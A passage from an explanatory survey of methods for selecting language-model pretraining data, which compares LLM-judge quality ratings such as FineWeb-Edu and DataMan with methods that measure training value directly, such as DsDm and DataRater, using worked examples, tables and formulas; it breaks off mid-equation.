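Suppose the judge prefers an explanation of canal locks to a soup recipe with 88 per cent confidence, and the recipe to a shop page with 73 per cent. The canal text then scores 2 points above the recipe, and the recipe scores 1 point above the shop page. That puts the canal text 3 points above the shop page, so the judge should prefer it with 95 per cent confidence, even if the two were never compared directly.

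For each quality, the judge compared 250,000 pairs of texts, each in both orders, because judges tend to favour the text in one position. A model with 1.3 billion parameters learned to give scores that fit these comparisons, and it agreed with the judge on over 93 per cent of new pairs. It then scored 260 billion tokens of SlimPajama.

Wettig and colleagues selected 30 billion of these tokens in two ways. They either took the top-scoring documents or drew documents at random with probabilities that rose with the score:

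$$p(d_i)\propto e^{s_i/\tau}.$$

Here τ is a temperature, unrelated to Kendall's tau. With τ = 2 and scores scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a document two standard deviations above the mean is only 2.7 times as likely as an average one to be drawn first, so the selected data still includes plenty of ordinary text.

New models with 1.3 billion parameters were then trained for one pass on each selection. They were tested with worked examples in the prompt and without fine-tuning.

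| Selection | Reading | Common sense | World knowledge | Average of 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.9 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| Writing style, τ = 2 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 14.1 | 45.0 |
| Required expertise, τ = 2 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 15.0 | 46.0 |
| Facts and trivia, τ = 2 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 15.6 | 46.2 |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 15.7 | 46.7 |
| Educational value, top only | 54.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
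| Required expertise, top only | 52.8 | 48.7 | 14.3 | 43.9 |
| Random, 50 per cent more text | 52.9 | 57.0 | 15.9 | 46.8 |

Selecting for educational value helped most. With τ = 2, it improved scores on all ten tests, and the model trained on the selected text did about as well as one trained on 50 per cent more randomly selected text.

Writing style is the most informative failure. The judge identified good style almost perfectly in the clear cases, yet selecting for it did not change average performance. As in DataComp-LM, agreement with people about good text did not predict how useful the text was for training.

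Wettig and colleagues also trained learners on the text rated lowest for each quality, and none of these selections gave a meaningful overall gain. This strengthens the evidence that ratings can predict training value. But the effect depended on the test, since selecting text low in facts, or text requiring little expertise, improved results on all three common-sense tests.

Small differences in the table may not be reliable. In another experiment, the researchers kept the training text the same and changed only its order. Going from easy to difficult raised the average by 0.6 points compared with a random order, and going from difficult to easy raised it by 0.5. Because opposite orders helped about equally, a difference of half a point may be chance. The 1.8-point difference for educational value is more likely to be real.

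As with Ask-LLM, scoring is worthwhile only if developers reuse the scores. Scoring the corpus took 520 H100 hours, and one training run took 200. The best selection matched the results of training for 50 per cent longer, which saved about 100 hours per run. The total saving would therefore exceed the scoring time by the sixth run, not counting the use of GPT-3.5.

Some highly rated documents were about schools or universities but taught nothing. Wettig and colleagues call this an educational shortcut and suggest that a better prompt or a stronger judge model might remove it. The ratings also affected whose writing was selected. When the researchers used the ratings for required expertise to select a tenth of a collection of personal and company web pages, they kept 22 per cent of the pages associated with postdoctoral fellows and 6 per cent of those associated with the word "mommy".

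### FineWeb-Edu: marks out of five for teaching

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) applied one of these qualities, educational value, to a far larger corpus. Llama-3-70B-Instruct rated 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5, adding a point for each criterion a page met. The first point was for giving some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and the second was for touching on educational matters in a superficial or disorganised way. The third was for coherently introducing key concepts from school curricula, the fourth for resembling a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises, and the fifth for being perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. The model had to justify the total in up to 100 words before giving it.

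The researchers chose the school level to keep the judge from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. When Ali and colleagues later drew on about 450,000 of these ratings, they found only 11 pages with a 5, the top mark.

The researchers trained a simple regression on embeddings using 410,000 of the ratings and tested it on the other 50,000. At a threshold of 3, its F1 score, which reflects both the good pages it missed and the bad ones it let in, was 82 per cent. That threshold reduced FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

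To test the selection, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. FineWeb-Edu raised scores on MMLU from 33 to 37 per cent and on ARC, a school science test, from 46 to 57 per cent. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next-best open dataset for that test needed 300 billion to match that score.

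The losses were on other tests, such as HellaSwag. The researchers chose a threshold of 3 because it best balanced those tests against tests of knowledge and reasoning. They also measured the two learners' perplexity on different kinds of text, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Text to predict | Trained on FineWeb | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
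| Wikipedia on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 |
| Wikipedia on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| General web pages | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in African American English | 247 | 575 |

So the filter produced a learner that knows more school science and is worse at everyday language. Perplexity on tweets more than doubled.

Much of the gain may come from the change in subject matter. FineWeb-Edu contains more about education, history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. *Organize the Web* recovered most of the filter's average gain with random documents in the same mix of topics and formats. The judge's ratings may therefore have helped mainly by selecting the right kinds of page, while ranking pages within each kind added little.

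The idea that educational text is good for training came from people, not from Llama. The rubric they gave Llama is about teaching children and never mentions language models. They guessed that text rated highly on it would also be good training data, then confirmed this by training models. FineWeb-Edu is therefore good evidence that ratings of educational value predict training value on school-like tests, but it is not evidence that Llama knew they would.

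### Wikipedia style and inflated ratings

An educational classifier could be responding to the way educational text usually sounds. To test this, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two classifiers that NVIDIA had built in a similar way with ratings from other judges.

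| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 |

At a threshold of 3, between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages failed originally but passed after rewriting. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper gives about 7 per cent in its abstract and 6 per cent in its results. The FineWeb-Edu classifier normally keeps only about 9 per cent of FineWeb's tokens, so rewriting every page might enlarge the selection by more than half. Its average scores rose in all 26 subject areas the researchers examined.

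The researchers then checked whether the problem began with the judge. Master's students applied the FineWeb-Edu rubric to 100 documents, with three students marking each, and their marks averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. The gap would probably be smaller on random pages, because of how the researchers chose the sample. They picked documents whose classifier scores changed most with rewriting, then balanced the sample across the judge's marks. Balancing gave it a much larger share of high marks than the web has, and unusually high marks are more likely to be overestimates.

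It is also debatable how much of the effect is bias. The rubric rewards coherence and clear writing, so a tidier version of the same page should earn a somewhat higher mark. A rewriting model may also leave out advertisements and menus. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train any models on the pages, so they couldn't tell whether the rewritten pages were better training text or only looked better.

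### Training on rewritten and rejected text

*From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) describes ELMOD, a German and English model small enough to run on a phone. The researchers had Mistral-Small-24B rate 1.4 million documents for educational quality from 0 to 5, and trained a classifier to reproduce the ratings. They trained six versions of their 2.7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens each and compared them on German tests.

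| Training text | Result on German tests |
|---|---|
| Rejected by hand-written rules | Worst, though the model still learned |
| Passed the rules, any rating | Better |
| Rating of at least 1 | No further gain |
| Rating of at least 2 | Better again |
| Rating of at least 3 | No further gain |
| Originally rated 1.5 to 2, then rewritten | Level with ratings of at least 2 or 3 |

The text had scored just below the threshold of 2 before it was rewritten, but a model trained on the rewritten version did as well as one trained on text that had passed. So rewriting can make text more useful for training, and a classifier that scores rewritten text higher isn't necessarily wrong. This only partly answers the charge of style bias, because Gold and colleagues had the text rewritten as textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs, not as Wikipedia articles, and the rewriting model, Qwen3-8B, could have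 added information that wasn't in the original text.

More than half of the German corpus scored between 0 and 1, yet discarding that text made no difference. The best-rated text also did no better than text that was merely good enough. The ratings predicted training value around a score of 2, and apparently nowhere else on the scale, so they can serve as a filter but fall well short of a reliable ranking of documents. Each selection had only one training run, which could have missed small differences.

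### The same rubric in other languages

Ali and colleagues made the most careful comparison of these ratings with human opinion. Fifteen annotators used the FineWeb-Edu rubric to rate 511 English documents, and each document received three ratings. In a pilot, some of them partly misunderstood the task despite having the written rubric, so the researchers added a training session. Afterwards, a majority of the annotators agreed on 78.5 per cent of the documents.

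The researchers machine-translated the documents into 35 European languages and asked a range of models to rate them. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, did much worse than the rest. Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-3.1-24B and Llama-3.3-70B did best, and most models performed about equally well across languages. Real web pages in Irish or Maltese may be harder to judge than these translations.

Small copies of those three judges ranked web documents in very similar orders, with Spearman correlations above 0.87. If the scores follow bell curves, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of at least 0.68, whereas no two Ask-LLM judges had a tau above 0.42. Newer models and a more detailed rubric probably explain much of the increase in agreement. However, the copies all used the same embedding model, which must also have made their rankings more similar.

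Gemma's copy tended to give higher scores than Mistral's, and Mistral's higher scores than Llama's, so a fixed threshold of 3 would have been stricter for Llama's copy than for Gemma's. Ali and colleagues instead set a percentile threshold for each copy and kept a document only if it scored above all three.

They tested the result by training 2-billion-parameter models in 13 languages. The baseline was FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus filtered with hand-written rules. With the cutoff at the 60th percentile, filtering by ratings kept 4.8 per cent more text than the rules did, and final test performance was 4.6 per cent better. At the 70th percentile, it kept 15.8 per cent less text, and performance was 7.2 per cent better. The same classifiers worked for Arabic, Thai and Chinese, which were not in their training data. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a separate attempt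 to reproduce the educational classifier for Arabic.

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about 5 million documents from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which had itself been trained to imitate a model's ratings. They then trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the untranslated text. They did the same with the fastText classifier from DataComp-LM, which had beaten Ask-LLM.

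Learners with 1 billion parameters averaged between 40.9 and 41.5 per cent across the four combinations of classifier and embedding model, so filtering by a judge's opinion of educational value was about as useful as filtering by resemblance to instructions and explanations. One version of the educational classifier learned only from English, yet it selected better multilingual text than hand-written rules did. This counts against the crudest version of the style explanation, that the classifier responds only to particular English words and phrases.

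### How model developers use the ratings

By 2026, copied ratings were a standard part of building a language model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models whose developers used quality classifiers. For ELMOD, Gold and colleagues kept text rated at least 2 for pre-training and rewrote text rated just below that, which turned 84 billion tokens into 73 billion.

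Ratings can also supply training examples for a filter that needs even less compute. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on models for phones and laptops, describes a fastText classifier whose positive examples included documents that a language model had scored above 4, along with instructions and textbook-like text. The model's scores replace some of the choices people would otherwise make about the reference text.

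*Gaperon* is an exception because its developers deliberately avoided educational value, suspecting that educational filters produce models specialised in benchmarks. Their judge instead rated accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness. In a small trial, models trained on the top-rated tenth of the text did about as well as models trained on FineWeb-Edu. The full-sized models scored lower on benchmarks than most others of similar size. But when another language model judged passages they had written, the versions trained mainly on text selected this way tended to be rated best in both French and English.

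Godey and colleagues also found that quality classifiers gave very high scores to leaked benchmark questions. A filter could therefore raise test scores just by increasing the share of leaked questions in the training text. How much this contributes to published gains is unclear, though leaks don't seem to explain DataComp-LM's results on MMLU and HellaSwag. This is another way a rating could predict test results without predicting what most developers want from a model.

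### DataMan: asking the model for the criteria

In all these projects, people decided which qualities to rate. For *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to decide. They describe their approach as "prompting LLMs to self-identify which criteria benefit its performance", which sounds like an appeal to self-knowledge.

DataMan asked GPT-4 indirectly what makes text good or bad for pre-training. It showed GPT-4 texts with unusually high or low perplexity and asked it to explain why. Perplexity is related to what a model gains from pre-training, so the paper reasoned that the causes of unusual perplexity should reveal what makes text good or bad for the model.

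The researchers derived 14 criteria from the replies. Thirteen are specific: accuracy, coherence, consistent language, density of meaning, novelty of knowledge, focus on a topic, creativity, professionalism, consistent style, varied grammar, standard structure, originality and sensitivity. The last is an overall score. One criterion, presumably sensitivity, came from a reply in which GPT-4 refused to answer. The researchers inferred that criterion from the refusal, in which the model hadn't identified anything about its own learning.

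*DataMan* trained a small model to rate each criterion from 1 to 5 and to recognise 15 subject areas, then used it to rate a corpus of 447 billion tokens. As in *QuRating*, the learners had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion selected tokens. They outperformed learners trained on QuRating's selections. The best one trained on documents with an overall score of 5. It beat a learner trained on 50 per cent more randomly selected text, whereas QuRating's best learner had only roughly matched such a learner.

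DataMan's overall score did best, although the Portuguese project had found overall quality too vague to rate. The results may differ because DataMan's overall score came with thirteen specific scores, which specify what "overall" covers.

These results support the claim that a judge's ratings can predict which text improves a learner, but they don't show that the criteria drew on self-knowledge. The main text describes no control for self-knowledge, and the design would make it hard to detect because no model predicted what would improve that same model. GPT-4 explained the perplexities. The paper doesn't name the model that produced them, but it was almost certainly not GPT-4, because users can't obtain the probabilities GPT-4 gives to a text they supply. Another model did the rating, and the learner was a new model.

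DataMan's criteria look like ordinary writing advice. A teacher might well mark an essay on accuracy, coherence, focus, originality and varied grammar, and GPT-4's training data included a great deal of such advice. We can't tell from the comparison with QuRating whether the source of the criteria improved the results, because DataMan also used a different judge, rating method and corpus.

Peng and colleagues also found that the ratings correlated only weakly with perplexity, which counts against the premise. The criteria came from explanations of perplexity, so if GPT-4 had identified the real causes, one would expect the ratings to track perplexity. A possible defence is that bad text can have either very high perplexity, like gibberish, or very low perplexity, like a repeated phrase, and a correlation would miss a relationship of that shape. That defence would need evidence that the ratings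 do fall at both ends.

A simple control would be to swap the labels, telling GPT-4 that the high-perplexity texts had low perplexity and vice versa. If it still named coherence, accuracy and originality, the criteria would not depend on the perplexities. One could also ask GPT-4 for a marking scheme for essays, have the same judge rate the same corpus by both sets of criteria, and train a learner on each selection. There would be reason to think that the replies contained more than common advice only if DataMan's criteria produced the better learner. A further experiment, in which GPT-4 was also the learner, would be needed to show that the extra knowledge was about GPT-4 itself.

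## DsDm and other methods that measure training value instead of asking

When *DataMan* asked GPT-4 what makes text good for training, the answers resembled ordinary writing advice. Several selection methods instead train models on different texts and see which models improve, or do something close to this. They don't ask a model for its opinion, so they can't show self-knowledge, but they supply the measurements needed to check whether a judge can predict training value.

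### From training runs to a weight for each document

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, treat data selection as an optimisation problem. They start with candidate documents, a training procedure and some target tests. The best selection S of k documents is the one that gives the trained model the lowest loss L on those tests:

$$S^*=\underset{|S|=k}{\arg\min}\;L(S).$$

Nothing in this definition refers to good writing or useful knowledge. However, finding the best selection by trial would mean training a model on every possible subset. DsDm therefore predicts the loss with a datamodel, a tool that Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022. In its original form, researchers train many models on random subsets, record the loss of each, and fit a function that predicts the loss from the subset. DsDm uses a linear function, in which every document adds a fixed amount:

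$$\hat L(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i.$$

The method then keeps the k documents with the lowest weights θ.

Suppose a corpus consists of two nearly identical explanations of canal locks, a soup recipe and a shop page. A developer wants to train on two of the four documents, so they train a model on each possible pair and measure its test loss.

| Training pair | Measured loss | Fitted loss |
|---|---|---|
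| Locks 1 and locks 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Locks 1 and soup | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Locks 1 and shop page | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Locks 2 and soup | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Locks 2 and shop page | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Soup and shop page | 3.4 | 3.2 |

The least-squares fit gives each explanation of locks a weight of 1.3, the soup recipe 1.4 and the shop page 1.8. This correctly ranks the shop page last, but the method would select the two explanations, which have a fitted loss of 2.6. Their measured loss is 2.8, and pairing either explanation with the recipe gives a lower measured loss. A linear datamodel assumes that a document has the same effect whatever else is in the training set, so it can't account for how little the second explanation adds to the first.

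With four documents the fit is unnecessary, because the developer has already tried every pair. Engstrom and colleagues had 217 million candidates, made by cutting C4 into pieces of 1,024 tokens. Fitting the weights by regression would have required thousands of training runs or more. Instead, they trained four 125-million-parameter models, each on a random 38 per cent of C4, and used a technique called TRAK to estimate the weights from the models' gradients. DsDm's weights are therefore estimates of influence, which can mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that a training example may get a high influence score because of a feature that merely accompanies the relevant one.

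### What DsDm selected

Engstrom and colleagues first selected data separately for four target tests: SQuAD, Jeopardy quiz questions, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) and simple algorithmic puzzles. They used some of each test's examples to select the data and others to measure the result. On all four tests, a 125-million-parameter model trained on DsDm's selection did as well as a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on randomly selected text with ten times the compute. The two comparison methods, DSIR and a classifier, select text that resembles the target test. They matched DsDm on LAMBADA but didn't consistently beat random selection on SQuAD or the puzzles.

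DsDm also tested text that its weights ranked lower. Performance fell as the selection grew to include this text, and a model trained on the lowest-ranked text did much worse than one trained on random text. Sachdeva and colleagues never trained on the bottom of Ask-LLM's ranking, so the order of DsDm's ranking is better supported than that of Ask-LLM's.

The selected text is odd. For SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, the published samples from the very top of the ranking include:

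- a garbled advertisement for leather sofas in Toronto, which asks what style the reader wants
- a dictionary entry for "adventurer", followed by "There can be adventurer profiles" again and again
- a page selling preparation material for an IBM exam
- a shop description of drumsticks that repeats itself.

The examples from the very bottom include a transcript of a talk about machine learning and the brain, lines of Shakespeare with line numbers, and a list of pirated films. DSIR and the classifier chose passages about the Greek Old Testament, Soviet wartime government and medieval churches. A person asked to pick good training text would surely prefer those passages to the sofa advertisement, and an Ask-LLM judge probably would too.

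Engstrom and colleagues note that the top samples often contain something like a question and answer, but so do many of the worst ones, which they compare to mislabelled examples. Repetition may also help with SQuAD, where the answer is usually a phrase the model has to copy from the passage, although nobody has tested this explanation. For Jeopardy and the puzzles, much of the top-ranked text looked like nonsense.

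The samples make the selection look stranger than it was as a whole, because they come from the top and bottom 0.01 per cent of the ranking. Each is also only an excerpt of about 500 characters from a piece several thousand characters long. Nobody asked people to rate the pieces, so there is no figure for how far DsDm departs from human opinion.

### Broader tests, and text that resembles good sources

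Developers usually want a model that does well on more than one test, so Engstrom and colleagues selected data for SQuAD, Jeopardy and LAMBADA together and tested the resulting models on 15 other benchmarks. This time the classifier and DSIR selected text resembling Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit, as developers of large models had done. The table averages the published accuracies for learners with 1.3 billion parameters. The last column is for a learner with 1.8 billion parameters, trained on randomly chosen text with twice the compute.

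| Tests (three of each kind) | Random | Classifier | DSIR | DsDm | Random, double compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 54.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
| Language understanding | 61.2 | 59.4 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 27.1 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 33.0 | 29.3 |
| Symbolic puzzles | 9.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| World knowledge | 29.7 | 31.8 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| All 15 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 35.2 | 38.3 | 38.3 |

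Selecting data with DsDm improved results as much as doubling the compute. Training on text that resembled respected sources gave slightly worse results than training on random text. This finding most directly challenges ordinary ideas of quality. *DataComp-LM* later found the same for text chosen by a classifier trained on Wikipedia.

However, almost all of the harm comes from the three symbolic puzzles, which include copying and matching brackets. On the other 12 tests, random text, the classifier and DSIR all average between 43 and 44. It is therefore safer to conclude that resemblance to good sources didn't help than that it did general damage. *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) similarly reports that people's opinion of a whole web corpus did not seem to affect how well models trained on it performed.

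DsDm's gain is just as uneven. Nearly all of it is in reading comprehension and world knowledge, which SQuAD and Jeopardy test, while the HellaSwag score fell from 44.9 to 42.3. In another experiment, selecting for LAMBADA alone made a model worse at world knowledge than random selection did. DSIR and the classifier were aimed at the same three tests as DsDm and still failed to beat random selection, so knowing the target tests wasn't enough. DsDm's weights measure value for those tests, and a developer who chooses the tests badly will get the wrong data.

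### Text that separates strong models from weak ones

In *Predictive Data Selection*, Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) take models that other people have already trained and look for documents on which the better models have lower loss, without estimating influence. They hypothesize that text that reveals a model's abilities in this way also helps a model learn those abilities. A list of phone numbers, for example, would score poorly because it is about as unpredictable to a strong model as to a weak one.

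The researchers ranked six Llama models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, by their average score on 12 benchmarks. For each document, they computed every model's loss per character, C. If the models are numbered from worst to best, the document's score is the share of pairs in which the better model has the lower loss:

$$s=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}\mathbb{1}[C_i>C_j].$$

Six models make 15 pairs, so a document that orders 12 pairs correctly scores 0.8. Shum and colleagues scored 900,000 documents this way. They then trained a fastText classifier to tell the highest-scoring documents, about 200,000 of them, from a similar number of the lowest-scoring, and used it to select a tenth of a larger corpus.

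| Training text for a model with 1 billion parameters | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|
| Random, 30 billion tokens | 28.1 |
| Low perplexity, 30 billion | 29.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier, 30 billion | 31.1 |
| DataComp-LM's fastText classifier, 30 billion | 31.2 |
| Predictive Data Selection, 30 billion | 33.4 |
| Random, 300 billion | 31.3 |

Models trained on the selected text did better than models trained on ten times as much random text, and better than models trained on text chosen by the classifier that had beaten Ask-LLM in *DataComp-LM*. With 3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the new method scored 39.5 and that classifier scored 37.8.

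The selected websites again differ from what a rubric would favour. Wikipedia's share of the text rose from 0.36 to 3.12 per cent, but the share of a large fan-fiction site also rose, from 0.12 to 0.74 per cent, and that of Literotica, an erotic-story site, from 0.06 to 0.45 per cent. The FineWeb-Edu rubric would give most such stories a low mark, and the Ask-LLM rubric might count some of them as harmful. Long stories may still help the learner follow a text, since its LAMBADA score rose from 19.0 to 23.5, while selection with the FineWeb-Edu classifier lowered it to 18.2.

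This method relies on a correlation across finished models, so it measures training value less directly than DsDm does. In early trials with models from several families, the data it selected did no better than random data. Shum and colleagues attribute this to noise from the models' different sensitivities to prompts. Some of the learned features also look accidental. Words such as "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" count strongly against a document, which may reflect the newer Llama models' greater exposure to text about the pandemic rather than their general ability.

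The benchmarks affect the scores only through their ranking of the six models, so any tests that ranked the models the same way would lead to the same selection. The method therefore depends less on particular tests than DsDm does, but it is also hard to aim at a particular ability.

### A rater that learns from training effects

Calian, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *DataRater*, train a small model to rate text by its effect on other models. The rater has 50 million parameters and gives each text x a number φ(x). Within a batch B of training text, the ratings become weights:

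$$w(x)=\frac{e^{\phi(x)}}{\sum_{x'\in B}e^{\phi(x')}}.$$

If a batch had only two texts, rated 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, so the first would affect the learner's next update far more. After two such updates, the algorithm measures the learner's loss on held-out text. It then works backwards through the updates to calculate how a small change in the rater would have changed that loss, and adjusts the rater accordingly. The researchers used eight learners with 400 million parameters and restarted them periodically so that the rater learned from different stages of training.

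The held-out text came from the same dataset as the training text. The rater therefore learned, without any benchmark, which parts of a dataset help a model predict the rest. Calian and colleagues then discarded the lowest-rated text and trained new models of four sizes. They used the smallest size to choose how much to discard.

| Dataset | Share discarded | HellaSwag, unfiltered | HellaSwag, filtered |
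|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (least cleaned) | 75 per cent | 41.5 | 46.2 |
| C4 before cleaning | 50 per cent | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| C4 | 10 per cent | 50.3 | 50.8 |

These scores are for models with 1 billion parameters. Across all datasets, model sizes and measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results. The gains on C4 were small, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data was slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

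Sachdeva and colleagues got good results with Ask-LLM when they kept only a tenth of C4, whereas the best choice here was to discard only a tenth. The two selection methods were judged by different aims. A model that has to predict all kinds of C4 text will perform worse if most kinds are removed from its training set, but a model that has to answer science questions may not.

On the Pile, DataRater gave low ratings to text with broken encoding, scanning errors, long stretches of blank space, tables of numbers and private encryption keys. Measured training value seems to match human judgement on broken text, and DsDm's strange preferences may come partly from choosing among texts that had already passed C4's cleaning rules. The ratings also depend on the target. DataRater gave low ratings to text in other languages, which is of little use for predicting a dataset that is over 97 per cent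 English. When the target was human-curated conversations instead, it strongly favoured forums and podcasts.

*MATES* (2024) measures an example's value more directly, by training the model in its current state on that example for one step and recording how its loss on reference text changes. A small model then learns to predict these effects for other examples. In a test with a 410-million-parameter model, selecting data by the one-step measurements beat DsDm, which relies on approximations and on models that have already finished training.

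DataRater and *MATES* suggest that training value doesn't have to be measured for every document. Their raters learn from measured effects, then predict the value of new text just by reading it. A language model could presumably learn to do the same, so the trouble with Ask-LLM's judges may be that nobody corrected their verdicts against the results of training.

### Cost and transfer to larger models

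Measuring training value takes a lot of compute relative to training a small model. According to the published counts, estimating DsDm's weights for C4 took about 9 × 10^20 operations, while one training run with 1.3 billion parameters took 2 × 10^20. If the selection saves as much compute as each run uses, as the comparison with double compute suggests, the total savings exceed the compute used to estimate the weights by the fifth run. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, estimating the same weights would add only about 16 per cent to the compute for a single run.

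Training DataRater took 58 per cent of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters. The largest saving per run was 47 per cent, so the rater saves more compute than its training used only from the second run at the earliest. Shum and colleagues describe their method as extremely lightweight because it trains no large models, but it runs six Llama models over 900,000 documents. Assuming 900 tokens per document and a combined 138 billion parameters, this takes about 2 × 10^20 operations, slightly more than training one of their models with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens.

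Small learners are useful only if their results carry over to large ones. DsDm's weights came from models with 125 million parameters and improved models ten times that size. DataRater's ratings came from learners with 400 million parameters and worked for models with 50 million to 1 billion. These results are encouraging, but none of the learners had more than 3 billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues' experiment with shuffled text showed that the same text can help a model of one size and harm a model of another. Calian and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their method can train raters directly on extremely large models.

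### Measured value and verbal ratings

The obvious way to test a judge is to measure the training value of some documents, ask the judge to rate them, and compute the correlation. No published study appears to have done this, probably mainly because the measurements take so much compute. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, note that removing one example and retraining takes a prohibitive amount of compute, and that even approximations of this method need hundreds of training runs.

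The closest substitute is the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, which tests scores for whole fine-tuning datasets, including scores from QuRating's models. Averaged over three base models, ratings for required expertise correlated with performance at 0.69 in mathematics and 0.72 in science, but they did not predict performance well in medicine or general text. Ratings for educational value, which had worked best in pre-training, had average correlations between about -0.2 and 0.2 in five of the six subject areas.

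These figures are weak evidence about judges in general. QuRating's models were trained to rate web pages, but here they had to rate instructions and answers. In addition, many of the datasets tested for each subject were about something else, so a score could do well in mathematics just by separating the datasets that contained mathematics from those that didn't. That may be why similarity to a trusted dataset on the same subject was the best predictor in the benchmark, even though similarity to the target had helped so little in DsDm's experiments.

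One can also compare models trained on data selected by measuring with models trained on data selected by asking. Shum and colleagues list results for several selection methods on C4, taking all but their own from the *MATES* experiments. Each model trained on 25 billion tokens, and each score is an average over eight tests.

| Selection method | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
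| Random | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| DSIR | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| DsDm | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| QuRating | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| MATES | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Predictive Data Selection | 44.9 | 46.8 |

QuRating did as well as DsDm on average, so selecting text by a judge's opinion of named qualities worked about as well as selecting it by estimated influence. Engstrom and colleagues had compared DsDm only with random selection, duplicate removal and filters based on similarity, not with a judge. The newer methods that measure training value did better than QuRating, though *MATES* did so by less than a point. DsDm and QuRating may have chosen different text despite their equal averages, since Ask-LLM's judges disagreed about most documents and the models trained on their selections were still similar.

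It wouldn't be hard to compare a judge's ratings directly with DsDm's weights. The weights cover C4, the corpus that Ask-LLM's judges scored, so a judge could rate a few thousand of the same pieces with very little compute. The prompt would have to name the target tests, because the weights depend on them. The researchers would also need to estimate the weights twice, from separate sets of models, to measure their noise. If the two estimates correlated at only 0.25, even perfectly accurate ratings would be expected to correlate with either estimate at no more than 0.5, the square root of 0.25.

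## In-context probing as a test of what a model's behaviour reveals

A model could carry information about an example's training value without being able to state it. Ask-LLM would miss this information because it depends on the judge's answer. Datamodels would find the value itself, but only by training models. Researchers who use in-context probing look for this information in a model's behaviour. They place a training example in the prompt and measure whether the model then predicts the answers to test questions better.

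Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*, used probing to choose fine-tuning data. They reasoned that an example that works well as a demonstration in the prompt should also be good to train on. They scored each example in Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions with model-written responses, by how many of 1,000 test tasks LLaMA-7B did better on when given that example as a demonstration. They then fine-tuned the same model on examples from different parts of the ranking. An automatic evaluator compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

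| Probing score | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52,002 | 25.4 |
| At most 0.5 | 9,542 | 11.0 |
| Above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.5 |
| Above 0.85 | 619 | 28.2 |

The second and third rows have similar numbers of examples, so quantity can't explain the gap between them. Answer length might explain part of it, because automatic evaluators tend to give higher scores to long answers, and the model trained on low-scoring examples gave answers less than half as long as those of the model trained on high-scoring ones.

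### From gradients to prompts

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, tried to explain why probing works by connecting it to influence, an estimate of how training on one example changes the loss on another.

The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. For a training example z, a test example z′ and a model with parameters θ, Jiao and colleagues compute influence as the inner product of two gradients:

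$$\mathrm{Infl}_{IP}(z',z)=\nabla L(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta).$$

A training step on z moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient of z, to

$$\hat\theta=\theta-\eta\nabla L(z;\theta),$$

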